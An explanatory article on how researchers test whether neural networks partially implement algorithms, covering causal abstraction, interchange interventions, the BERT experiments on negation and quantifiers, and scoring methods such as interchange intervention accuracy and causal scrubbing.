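# Partial Implementation of Algorithms by Neural Networks

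## What does it mean for a network to contain a theory in part?

Nobody writes out the steps a neural network follows. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs are right, so researchers have to examine the trained network to learn how it gets from an input to an output. They sometimes find steps that resemble an algorithm a person could have written for the same task, but the resemblance is often incomplete. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some groups of examples, they showed that an internal state of the network had the effects that one step of a short algorithm would have. They concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory"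 of word meaning and negation "at an algorithmic level".

The theory consists of two regularities. Replacing a specific word with a more general one, such as *flower* with *plant*, usually preserves truth. If the children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Negation reverses the direction of the inference, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but they could be holding other plants even if they are not holding flowers. These two regularities settle every example in the dataset, where the two sentences differ in a single noun and may or may not contain *not*. Even if a network gets every example right, we can still ask whether it does so by using the regularities. Defining "using" requires some technical concepts, part of them much older than BERT.

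### Three levels of description

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing machine must be described at three levels. His example was a cash register. The most abstract level describes what the register does and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions single out addition. The middle level describes how the register adds, including its notation for numbers and its procedure for combining them, such as the school method of starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The lowest level describes the physical material that carries out the procedure. Different materials can carry out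 the same one. A child with a pencil can add by the same method as a register full of transistors, and Marr mentions a machine built from a children's construction set that plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, and for networks the looseness that matters is between the top and middle levels. Two children can agree on every sum while one carries digits and the other counts up from the larger number. Their input-output behaviour (the output they give for each input) is the same, but their algorithms differ. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits, so mistakes can reveal the procedure. For 27 + 15, a child who forgets to carry gets 32, while one who loses count gets 41 or 43. But if the children make no mistakes, we cannot infer their procedures from their answers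 alone.

A theory of a task states its regularities, and an algorithm is a procedure that uses them. Marr put the theory at the top level and the algorithm in the middle, and he complained that early artificial intelligence research had mistaken programs for theories. In his terms, the phrase "a theory at an algorithmic level" looks like a slip. The 2020 paper uses the two words almost interchangeably, but this does little harm once the distinction is clear. Geiger and colleagues wrote their algorithm, INFER, in four lines. It works out how the two nouns are related and stores the result in a variable, *lexrel*. It then checks for *not*, returning the reverse of *lexrel* if the word is present and *lexrel* unchanged otherwise.

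A table that lists every pair of nouns twice, once with *not* and once without, and gives the right answer for each entry always agrees with INFER on those nouns. But it has no entry for the general fact that negation reverses the relation, and no place that holds the relation between two nouns before the check for *not*. Embedding the theory at an algorithmic level means having something inside that holds this relation, as *lexrel* does in INFER.

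### An algorithm as a causal model

The literature defines "does the job of" in causal terms, starting by treating the algorithm as a causal model. Each variable in a causal model has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. Input variables instead take their values from outside the model. Intermediate variables lie between input and output, and INFER has only one, *lexrel*. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value while leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

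In *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), Icard argues that programs in general can be treated this way. He defines an intervention as an edit to the program that sets the chosen variables at the start and modifies every later instruction so that none can overwrite them. Running the edited program shows what would have happened under the intervention. A program therefore determines both its outputs and much of what would happen under interventions, and two programs with identical outputs can differ in how they respond to interventions.

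Adding three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, is a simple example that shows the difference. The algorithm in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) computes S = *x* + *y*, copies *z* into a variable *w*, and then adds S and *w*. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. If we set S to 9 by hand, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, even though *x* and *y* are still 1 and 2, because in this algorithm they affect the output only through S.

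Another algorithm computes T = *y* + *z* first and then *x* + T. Addition is associative, so the two algorithms give the same output on every input, but the second has no variable S to set. Finding out which one a network follows therefore requires intervening on the network.

### Exchanging states between two runs

A network's internal states are long lists of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which list, if any, stands for 9, so an experimenter who wants to intervene cannot simply type in a 9. An interchange intervention takes the value from a second run instead. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces part of its internal state with the state that another input, the source, produced in the same place.

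The algorithm outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 on the source input (4, 5, 6). On the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9. If the algorithm runs on the base again with S taken from the source, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. In general, if the base is (*x*, *y*, *z*) and the source is (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′), the output after the exchange is *x*′ + *y*′ + *z*.

The experimenter first needs an alignment for the network, a hypothesis that pairs each variable of the algorithm with a place in the network and specifies how to read the value there. Suppose it pairs S with a group of neurons, L. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the state of L, then starts it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites L with the recorded state when the computation reaches L, and lets the remaining layers finish. If L plays the role of S, the output is 12. An output of 6 would mean that the exchange made no difference, and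 15 would suggest that L carries the whole sum rather than just its first part.

A single success proves little, as this pair of inputs shows. If the network adds from the other end and L holds T, the exchange brings in 5 + 6 = 11, and the output is again 1 + 11 = 12. The two hypotheses predict the same output whenever the source exceeds the base by the same amount in *x* as in *z*, here 3. A walk-through of the example by the Stanford AI Lab keeps the source (4, 5, 6) but uses (1, 3, 5) as the base. The first algorithm then predicts 9 + 5 = 14 and the second predicts 1 + 11 = 12, so one exchange can distinguish them.

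The test therefore requires agreement on all pairs of base and source. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs. Suppose the network outputs *x*′ + *y*′ + *z* every time. Then the sources (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 0) must leave states in L that have the same effect on the output, since both make S equal to 9. The base's own *x* and *y* no longer affect the output after the exchange, so whatever they contribute to it normally passes through L. L may well contain some trace of *z*, but that trace has no effect. Geiger and colleagues show that if a second place passes the same test for *w*, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network always have matching effects.

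This strong result establishes what L stands for and what the network does with it afterwards, but not how the network gets from *x* and *y* to the state of L. A memorised table of the hundred possible pairs would fit the result as well as an adding circuit would. Showing that the network implements an algorithm with finer steps would require separate tests.

Under causal abstraction, a network can implement an algorithm without looking like it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) break every alignment down into three operations: ignoring the neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, grouping the rest into one cluster per variable, and treating many different states of a cluster as a single value. A densely connected network can therefore have an abstraction with only a few arrows. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger,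 Harding and Icard (2025) use the same relation to explain what it takes for any physical system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. They add that much then depends on which alignments one allows.

### Why it is not enough to find the information

Many researchers first ran an easier experiment using a probe. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict a given value from a network's internal states. If a probe can recover *x* + *y* from L, then L contains that information, but the network may not use it.

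The 2021 paper shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its middle layer has three cells, which hold *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*. The output is a weighted sum of these cells with weights 0, 1 and 0, so it copies the second cell. A probe on the first cell reads *x* + *y* without error. But replacing that cell's value on the base input (1, 2, 3) with its value on the source input (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6. Replacing the second cell's value in the same way changes the output to 15. No single cell can be replaced to give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, the output expected if the network computed *x* + *y* first and then added *z*.

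If we change the output weights to 1, 0 and 1, the network adds the first cell to the third. Its output stays the same on every input, and because the middle layer is unchanged, so is the result of every probe of that layer. But the exchange at the first cell now yields 12. Two networks can therefore have the same outputs and the same probe results in that layer, even though only one of them computes the sum by way of S.

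Probes are still useful. A large network has far too many places to try an interchange intervention at every one, and a probe can suggest which are worth trying.

### Four ways of being partial

Causal abstraction either holds or fails, and it fails if even one exchange in a million does. Geiger and colleagues did not expect a trained network to meet that standard on a realistic task, so the interesting claims are about networks that meet it only partially. "Partially" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

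The match may hold for only some inputs. For example, a network might form S when *x* and *y* are both below 5 and compute the total another way otherwise. Any two inputs with small *x* and *y* can then exchange states with the result the algorithm predicts, but the prediction can fail when an exchange involves any other input. An interchange-consistent subset is a set of inputs in which every pair can exchange states with the predicted result. The 2020 claim about BERT is based on such subsets.

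A theory may hold for only some of its steps. The experimenter may find S at L and confirm it on every pair, yet find no place that plays the role of *w*, perhaps because *z* reaches the output by several routes. This is normal for longer algorithms, since each intermediate variable needs its own place and its own exchanges, and some may pass while others fail.

The match may also hold for only a share of the interventions, which later work turned into an accuracy score. This share doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose the thousand inputs are split into two halves, and every exchange within a half succeeds while every exchange across the halves fails. Exactly half of the million exchanges succeed, and each half of the inputs is a perfectly consistent subset. If the same number of failures were scattered at random, the share would be the same, but no large group of inputs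 would be free of failures. The Stanford AI Lab also points out that a network can have perfect accuracy on the task but imperfect accuracy under exchange.

Finally, the match may hold only within the range tested. The algorithm for three-number addition works for numbers of any size, but a million successful exchanges with the digits 0 to 9 don't show what a network would do with 12 or 4,000. It might still follow the algorithm, or it might do something that nobody would call addition.

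These can occur together, and an incomplete search can produce results that look like any of them. Geiger and colleagues ran the exchange on every pair of examples, but at only one place in BERT. They acknowledged that BERT might store the relation between the nouns in different places for different inputs, so they could have missed a larger match. They used "at least" in their conclusion because their result was a lower bound on what BERT had learned.

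## What did the first studies find inside language models?

For the BERT experiment, Geiger and colleagues built a dataset called Monotonicity NLI, or MoNLI. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. "Monotonicity" refers to the way negation reverses entailment. Because *dance* entails *move*, *not move* entails *not dance*.

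To make an example, they took a sentence from SNLI, a general collection of labelled sentence pairs, and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one from the lexical database WordNet. They checked the results by hand and threw out unnatural sentences. Each pair went into the dataset in both orders, so half the examples are labelled "entailment" and half "neutral". The noun is in the scope of *not* in 1,202 of the 2,678 examples. Every replacement noun also had to occur in SNLI's training sentences, so a network trained on SNLI could not fail just because a word was new to it.

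### BERT's answers before and after training on negation

After training on SNLI alone, BERT got 94.4% of the examples without negation right and 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so 2.2% means BERT answered nearly every negated example as if *not* were missing. INFER would behave the same way without the lines that check for *not* and reverse *lexrel*. SNLI provided little training in those steps, since only 38 of its examples have negation in both sentences. But adding a second collection with about 18,000 such examples hardly changed the results. Geiger and colleagues suspected that even those examples didn't require the reversal.

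They then trained BERT further on some of the negated examples. A network could memorise the label for each pair of nouns, so they used different nouns in the training and test examples. The test examples centre on six words, mostly *dog*, *building* and *ball*. These words appeared in SNLI, but not under negation in the MoNLI training examples. BERT scored 90.0% on the test, and its SNLI score fell only slightly, from 90.8% to 90.5%.

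Three other networks passed the same test. The simplest, which adds up word vectors and ignores word order, reached 95.5%, although its SNLI score fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. Geiger and colleagues considered all these scores weak evidence about internal structure, because no formal result links success on such a test to any particular way of computing the answer.

A later experiment with a related network, DeBERTa, shows how much MoNLI leaves untested. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) extended the negated examples to sentences with two negations, such as "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse". The two negations cancel, so the entailment keeps its original direction. Before training on MoNLI, DeBERTa scored 5.0% when one negation applied to the noun and 91.0% when two did. Afterward, it scored 100% with one and 8.9% with two. INFER would make the same mistake, because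 it reverses the relation once whenever it finds *not*.

However, DeBERTa did not simply look for the word *not*. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation doesn't apply to *horse*. INFER would reverse the relation anyway and get the answer wrong, but DeBERTa was right on 87.5% of such examples. On MoNLI itself, "reverse if *not* is present" and "reverse if a negation applies to the noun" always give the same answers, so a high score there isn't evidence for one rule over the other.

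### Looking for the relation inside BERT

BERT takes the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through twelve layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. Geiger and colleagues looked for *lexrel* in each layer's vectors for three tokens: the changed noun in the premise, the changed noun in the hypothesis, and the marker at the start of the input, whose final vector determines the answer. This gave them 36 places to check.

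The researchers first trained small linear probes, which could recover *lexrel* with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 places, all except the marker's first two layers. The probes could recover the final answer at 32 places. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels. These probes did much worse, so the good results didn't come from memorising examples. At layers 3 and 4 of the marker, the original probes could read *lexrel* but not yet reliably read the answer, which suggested that BERT might store the relation there before using it. But because probes could read *lexrel* almost everywhere, the results didn't show where BERT used it, or whether BERT used it at all.

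INFER's prediction for interchange interventions is simple because *lexrel* has only two values. Suppose the base's premise is a negated sentence about *trees* and its hypothesis is the same sentence about *elms*. The nouns go from general to specific, *not* reverses the relation, and the answer is "entailment". If the source goes from *pugs* to *dogs*, its *lexrel* has the opposite value, and putting that value into the base should change the answer to "neutral". A source that also goes from general to specific should not change the answer.

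Testing every ordered pair of examples takes about seven million exchanges at one place and would take almost 300 million at all 36, more than the researchers could run. They instead ran a random selection of exchanges at each place and picked the place where the successes clustered most. This was the vector for the hypothesis noun at layer 3, not the marker that the probes had pointed to.

The researchers ran the full set at that place. They then treated each example as a point in a graph and joined two points if exchanges in both directions had the predicted result. An interchange-consistent subset is then a clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another. No known fast method always finds the largest clique, so they repeatedly deleted the example with the fewest connections until only a clique remained. They found separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

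### How much do 98 examples show?

The largest subset contains 3.7% of MoNLI, and all four together contain 9.1%. The 98 examples in the largest subset form 9,604 ordered pairs (counting each example paired with itself), or about 0.13% of the seven million exchanges. Other exchanges also succeeded, but they didn't form a larger group that the search could find.

The subset of 98 also uses only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset. Geiger and colleagues took this as a good sign, since a coherent group of meanings is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But INFER works for any pair of nouns, so a match limited to 13 of them could reflect something BERT has learned about just those nouns.

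To put the sizes in context, Geiger and colleagues asked what would happen if exchanges had random effects. They imagined a graph in which a coin flip decides whether each pair of examples is joined. A group of *k* examples has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and all of them must come up heads. With *n* examples in total, the expected number of fully joined groups of size *k* is therefore

C(*n*, *k*) × (1/2)^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2),

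where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* examples out of *n*. For 2,678 examples and groups of more than 20, the result is below 10⁻⁸. This is an expected number of groups, but the chance of finding even one can't be higher. By the same formula, the largest group in such a graph would usually have 17 or 18 members, so coin flips do not explain 98.

But random effects are a weak alternative explanation to test against. Exchanges in a trained network succeed and fail in patterns, and many MoNLI examples share nouns or come from the same sentence, so an exchange that works for one example will often work for similar ones. Large subsets therefore form much more easily than they would if each exchange succeeded or failed independently at random. The better question is whether a place that doesn't hold *lexrel* could produce the same subsets.

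If a place carries nothing the network uses later, exchanging its state never changes the answer. INFER also predicts no change whenever the base and the source have the same *lexrel*. Since every pair of sentences appears in both orders, exactly 1,339 examples have each of the two *lexrel* values. If BERT answered all of them correctly, the examples with either value would pass every exchange at such a place. That set would be almost fourteen times as large as the subset of 98.

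To avoid this problem, Geiger and colleagues accepted only subsets that contain both values, so that some exchanges must reverse the answer. The test is more demanding when the two values are more evenly mixed. With 49 examples of each value, half of the 9,604 exchanges must reverse the answer, but with 97 of one and one of the other, only 194 must. The study reports "many" answer-changing exchanges in each subset but doesn't count them. The search also didn't require subsets to include sentences both with and without *not*. If every sentence in a subset contains *not*, or none does, the exchanges test the relation between the nouns but not whether BERT reverses it when *not* appears.

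Another possibility is that the place carries something closely related to *lexrel*. The vector for the hypothesis noun might record only that *plant* is a general word and *flower* a specific one. In a subset where each noun always plays the same part, this record would pass every exchange that *lexrel* passes, although it involves no comparison with the premise. It would fail for a noun like *dog*, which is general next to *pug* and specific next to *animal*. This alternative is hard to dismiss because the chosen place is directly above the hypothesis noun and only three layers up. Later work gives it some support. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) found a much fuller match to INFER in BERT by exchanging rotated parts of vectors, but the apparent relation split almost completely into the identities of the two nouns.

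Geiger and colleagues' own caveats all concern how far the match extends. They tested only one place in full, assumed that BERT uses the same place for every input, and exchanged whole vectors, although the relation might occupy only some of the numbers in them. Their search for subsets could also have missed a larger one. The search was strict, too, since one failed exchange was enough to keep two examples apart. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, accept groups in which at least 98% of pairs succeed. The true subset could therefore be much larger than 98 examples. But finding more examples that pass would not show whether BERT is comparing two nouns or recognising one of them.

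The 2020 experiment showed that, for a small and coherent group of examples, replacing one vector at layer 3 changes BERT's answer in the way a change to *lexrel* would. Probes could not have done this. But the result does not establish that BERT has even a partial theory of word meaning and negation unless we can rule out that the vector holds something simpler.

### Sentences with several quantifiers

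In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues examined an algorithm with many more steps. Their dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), contains pairs of sentences made from templates. Each sentence has a quantifier such as *every* or *no* before both the subject and the object, and may also have adjectives, adverbs and negation. Each pair is labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

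The algorithm that produces the labels is tree-shaped. It compares the words in matching positions, then combines the relation between the two adjectives with the relation between the two nouns to get the relation between the noun phrases. It continues through the verbs, negation and quantifiers until it has the relation between the whole sentences. Each of these relations is an intermediate variable.

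BERT answered 88.5% of the test examples correctly. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word, got only 46.3% right, although it scored 99.4% on the training data. The two networks differed in training as well as design. BERT had already learned from a large amount of text, while the LSTM started from random weights. Without that earlier training, BERT scored only about 49%.

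The researchers also trained both networks on the relations between the phrases inside each sentence, with those phrases presented separately. Without this extra training, BERT's test score fell to 54.5%. So BERT did not have to learn on its own that the relation between two noun phrases matters. But the training didn't determine where BERT stored such a relation when it processed a full sentence, or require BERT to use it to reach the answer, so both questions still had to be tested.

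For each variable, the researchers tried dozens of places in the network. At each place, they ran a million exchanges, one for every ordered pair from a sample of 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, and then looked for the largest consistent subset. The table gives the best result for each of the thirteen variables the study lists.

| Relation held by the variable | Largest subset in BERT (of 1,000) | Largest subset in the LSTM (of 1,000) |
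|---|---:|---:|
| Object noun phrases | 383 | 7 |
| Negation | 214 | 7 |
| Object adjectives | 141 | 9 |
| Subject quantifiers | 131 | 7 |
| Phrases including negation | 118 | 9 |
| Verb phrases | 114 | 4 |
| Verbs | 114 | 4 |
| Object nouns | 88 | 7 |
| Adverbs | 79 | 14 |
| Object quantifiers | 73 | 9 |
| Subject noun phrases | 67 | 10 |
| Subject adjectives | 67 | 25 |
| Subject nouns | 55 | 12 |

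The coin-flip formula gives about 15 examples for the largest group in a graph of 1,000. The LSTM's subsets are around that size or smaller, except for one of 25, while BERT's are all well above it. The relation between the object noun phrases stands out, with its best match at layer 4, at the position of the object adjective in the premise.

As in 2020, a place in the network that carries no information could pass many of these exchanges. The new study therefore called a pair of examples "impactful" if the algorithm predicts that the exchange will change the answer, and counted only subsets with at least one such pair. This made explicit what requiring two *lexrel* values had done before, but the protection is weaker here. In MoNLI, every change to *lexrel* reverses the answer, so if one example has the opposite value to the rest, its exchanges with all of them must change the answer. In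 MQNLI, changing the relation between the noun phrases often makes no difference because other words already determine the label. The subset of 383 examples has about 147,000 ordered pairs, and it would count even if only one of them were impactful.

The result for the 383 examples is unlikely to rest on so little evidence. The researchers also measured how often exchanges succeeded when the answer did change, and found that they did well at only a few places in BERT, although probes could read the relation between the noun phrases at nearly every place. Still, we can't tell from the size of a subset alone how many of its exchanges used the variable.

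The 2021 study chose better alternatives for comparison than its predecessor did. Geiger and colleagues compared the object noun-phrase variable with 22 close alternatives, which they made by adding one word to the four that the variable depends on or by leaving out one or two. None matched more than 383 examples. Leaving out both adjectives cut the subset to 88, so the adjectives clearly matter. But adding the subject noun of the premise gave 372, only eleven fewer, and such a small difference is weak evidence when it comes from a single sample of 1,000.

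Two of the alternatives bear directly on the doubt about MoNLI. In one, the variable depends only on the premise's object noun phrase, and in the other only on the hypothesis's. Neither variable compares the two phrases, which would have to happen later, yet their subsets contain 319 and 321 examples. The relation between the noun phrases does better than either, but most of the evidence for it is the size of its subset, which a much simpler variable can nearly match.

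Even if we accept the relation in every row of the table, the rows together don't show that BERT computes the whole tree. The researchers tested each variable with a reduced algorithm that computes that one relation and takes everything else straight from the words. Each row therefore describes a separate algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which matches BERT on its own subset of examples. In the full tree, the relations between the object adjectives and between the object nouns are inputs to the relation between the noun phrases. The subsets for these three variables have 141, 88 and 383 examples. That totals only 612 in a sample of 1,000, so there may be no example on which all three match.

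The 2021 experiments found several of the tree's variables in BERT, each for a minority of examples, but did not test whether BERT computes one from another. The study's abstract nevertheless concludes that BERT's representations "encode the compositional structure of MQNLI". To support this, researchers would have to exchange the relation between the adjectives, check that the state representing the noun phrases changes as the tree predicts, and then do the same for each later step on the same examples.

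## How is the match between network and algorithm scored?

One measure of a partial match is the size of the largest consistent subset, which the BERT experiments reported. Causal abstraction itself includes no such measure, because it requires an exact match and fails if a single exchange fails.

A network can be built to meet this standard. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand for a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair, stores the two results and compares them. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. All 6,561 exchanges for each stored result succeed, as do all 531,441 that replace both results at once from two different sources.

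Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. When an input serves as its own source, the exchange changes nothing, so a single wrong answer in ordinary use is enough to rule out a perfect match. Most other exchanges put the network into a combination of states that no real input produces. Training only improves the answers to real inputs, so it doesn't specifically train the network to handle these combinations as the algorithm would. The network's states also vary continuously. In the three-digit example, (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 0) both make S equal to 9, but they usually produce slightly different numbers in L, and the difference is occasionally enough to change the answer.

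### Counting successful exchanges

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of exchanges after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. For a set of *m* pairs of base *b* and source *s*,

IIA = (1/*m*) × Σ 1[N(*b*, *s*) = A(*b*, *s*)].

Here N(*b*, *s*) is the network's output after the exchange, and A(*b*, *s*) is the output the algorithm predicts. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ, and the sum runs over all *m* pairs. If some pairs matter more than others, a weighted average replaces the plain one. If every input is paired only with itself, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

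### Averages and worst cases

IIA is one of many possible scores. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, developed a general theory for scientific models, which are seldom exact. One of their examples is a climate model that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to two variables. To test it, one intervenes on the detailed model and summarises the result, then summarises the same intervention and applies it to the simple model. The two results should match. Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between them and take the largest value over all permitted interventions and background conditions. If that value is at most α, the simple model is an approximate abstraction to within α, and if it is zero, the abstraction is exact.

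Geiger and colleagues generalise interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) by leaving three choices open: how to compare two outcomes, how likely each intervention is, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. IIA compares outputs by exact equality and takes the mean.

A model of addition that works only in tens illustrates the choices. For 27 + 15, it adds 20 and 10 to get 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and it is right otherwise. Its average error is therefore 4.5, the figure Geiger and colleagues give. Its worst error is 10, and it matches the rounded sum exactly 55% of the time.

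The choice between average and worst case can reverse a ranking. Imagine a network that always answers one too high in the three-digit task, with or without an exchange. Its IIA is 0, but it is never off by more than 1. Another network is right on all but one of the million exchanges, and on that one it is off by 20. Its IIA is 0.999999, yet by the worst-case measure it is the poorer match. (If outputs count only as equal or unequal, the worst case is no help, since a single failure gives the lowest possible score.)

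Beckers and colleagues argue against always using the worst case, because it can depend on implausible ways of carrying out an intervention. A room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest freezing, but that is not what people mean by setting a room to 70°F. They therefore also define a compromise that averages over the background conditions and the likely ways of carrying out each intervention, then takes the worst intervention on the simple model.

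For the three digits, this would mean computing a separate average for each value of S and reporting the lowest. Only 9 + 9 makes S equal to 18, so 1% of sources have that value. A network that fails on every exchange from those sources and succeeds on all others has an IIA of 0.99 but scores 0 for S = 18. Whether that is a serious defect depends on the use. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input but allow a looser one for others.

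### Two networks with the same score

A middling average is harder to interpret than a high one. As an illustration, take two imaginary networks that answer all of 1,000 inputs correctly. Network A follows the algorithm on 750 of them, and any two of these can exchange states with the predicted result. An exchange that involves any of the other 250 succeeds half the time. The chance that both base and source come from the 750 is 0.75², so the IIA is

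0.75² + (1 − 0.75²) × 0.5 = 0.5625 + 0.21875 ≈ 0.78.

In network B, each exchange between different inputs simply has a 78% chance of success, whatever the inputs are. Its IIA is also 0.78.

The largest consistent subset in A has about 750 members. In B, two inputs can be in the same subset only if the exchange works in both directions, which has a probability of 0.78², or about 0.61. Replacing one half with 0.61 in the coin-flip formula from the BERT study gives a largest subset of about 20. A could reasonably be said to implement the algorithm for three quarters of its inputs. B has no comparable group of inputs, although the algorithm predicts the result of any single exchange equally well in both.

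Real scores fall in this range too. Li and colleagues found an IIA of about 0.78 at one place in a network trained on a small logic task, and had to divide up the inputs to learn what the score meant.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes an alternative test. Interchange interventions often change a variable's value, but causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not change the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is true, and makes as many as possible at once.

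Suppose the hypothesis is that L holds S, that another place M holds *z*, and that nothing else in the layer matters. To scrub a run on (1, 2, 3), the experimenter fills L with its state from a random input whose first two digits also add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). M gets its state from a random input ending in 3, such as (7, 7, 3), and the rest of the layer gets its state from any input. The output should still be 6. If the hypothesis has more steps, the procedure works backwards from the output and draws new random inputs at each step.

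The score compares the network's average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) before and after scrubbing. A hypothesis gets 100% if the loss stays the same and 0% if it rises to the level produced by shuffling the correct labels. A score of 72% is therefore not the share of replacements that worked, and it is not comparable to an IIA of 0.72.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The basic claim was that three components pass the important information to the output, and that each checks a specific property of the string. Two further claims covered how those components get their information. The score was 88% with one of these added to the basic claim, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. It fell because a more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, which here drew on up to 51 different inputs in a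 single run. With a small language model that continues repeated sequences, a simple hypothesis scored 35% and a revised one 86%. Most of the revisions let information travel by additional routes, so part of the improvement came from claiming less about what doesn't matter.

Causal scrubbing can reject a hypothesis that a perfect IIA seems to support. Suppose *z* reaches the output through M and also by another route. Exchanges at L leave both routes intact, so they all succeed. Scrubbing fills the extra route with a state from a random input, and the loss rises. Scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis at once, including the claim that only M carries *z*, which IIA for S does not test.

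Scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that interchange interventions refute. Suppose that L really holds *x* + *y* and the rest of the layer holds *z*, but the hypothesis is that both hold all three digits and that the last step takes *y* and *z* from L and *x* from the rest. Only identical inputs agree on all three digits, so scrubbing can't substitute activations from a different input, and the false hypothesis scores 100%. Copying L's activations from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5) shows that the hypothesis is false, because it predicts 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 and the network outputs 4 + 5 + 5 = 14.

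Because scrubbing compares average losses, it also doesn't detect replacements that improve as many answers as they worsen. Redwood Research describes a related problem with heuristics, rules that favour the right answer only on a limited class of inputs. A network may have a heuristic and another component that suppresses it where it doesn't apply. If the test data contain only inputs where the heuristic works, the suppressing component only makes the answers worse. If a hypothesis leaves that component out, scrubbing disables it, and the resulting improvement can hide losses from other things the hypothesis has missed, so an incomplete hypothesis may look complete.

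### Which pairs, and what counts as the same answer?

As in the BERT experiments, some exchanges will succeed even at a place that carries nothing the network uses, and how many depends on the variable. Two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7% of the time, so an unused place would get an IIA of 0.067 for S. For *lexrel* in BERT, which has two equally common values, it would get 0.5 if BERT answered every example correctly. An IIA of 0.5 is therefore well above this baseline for S but no better than it for *lexrel*.

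Testing only pairs for which the answer should change removes this allowance. If a place for *lexrel* passes every exchange that should leave the answer unchanged and 56% of those that should reverse it, its IIA is 0.78 over all pairs but 0.56 over the pairs whose answer should change. Researchers must also decide whether to include inputs that the network gets wrong. Li and colleagues leave them out, to separate errors in the interpretation from errors in the task. This is sensible for diagnosis, but the score then describes the network's behaviour only on inputs it already gets right.

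The score also depends on how severe the interventions are. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and compared it with simplified versions of itself, which served as the algorithm. One version kept the 256 of a layer's 512 units whose values varied most between images. Each test swapped the values of some retained units between two images in both networks. With this same simplified version, the networks agreed on the digit in 99.0% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

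There is also more than one way to decide whether two outputs agree. Asiaee's networks give a probability for each of the ten digits, and outputs can be compared by the most probable digit alone or by the whole set of probabilities. With half the units exchanged, one comparison scored 0.674 by the most probable digit and 0.578 by a measure of the distance between the probabilities. At exchange rates of 20% or less, the choice of measure made no detectable difference. So a network can usually give the answer the algorithm predicts but assign it quite the wrong probability, and IIA on the answers alone will miss this.

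### Scoring one step at a time

If an algorithm has several intermediate variables, each can have its own score. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) scored variables separately for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". The right continuation is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed an algorithm for how GPT-2 finds this name, with roles for 26 of its attention heads. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In simplified form, some heads mark the repeated name as the one to avoid, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

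In the unmodified model, exchanging the states of the copying heads had the predicted effect in 99.5% of tests. The intermediate step, in which other heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, scored 64.5% on the same kind of test. Heads with no role in the proposed algorithm scored about 1% on this step, so 64.5% is far more than an arbitrary choice of heads would give. But in about a third of tests, the step did not behave as the algorithm requires.

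Averaging the two scores would give 0.82 and hide the difference between them. If both steps had to succeed on the same pair of prompts, the score could be at most 0.645. The score for the last step is also less informative, since many different algorithms could end by copying a name to the output. It shows where the answer leaves the network but very little about how the network selected it.

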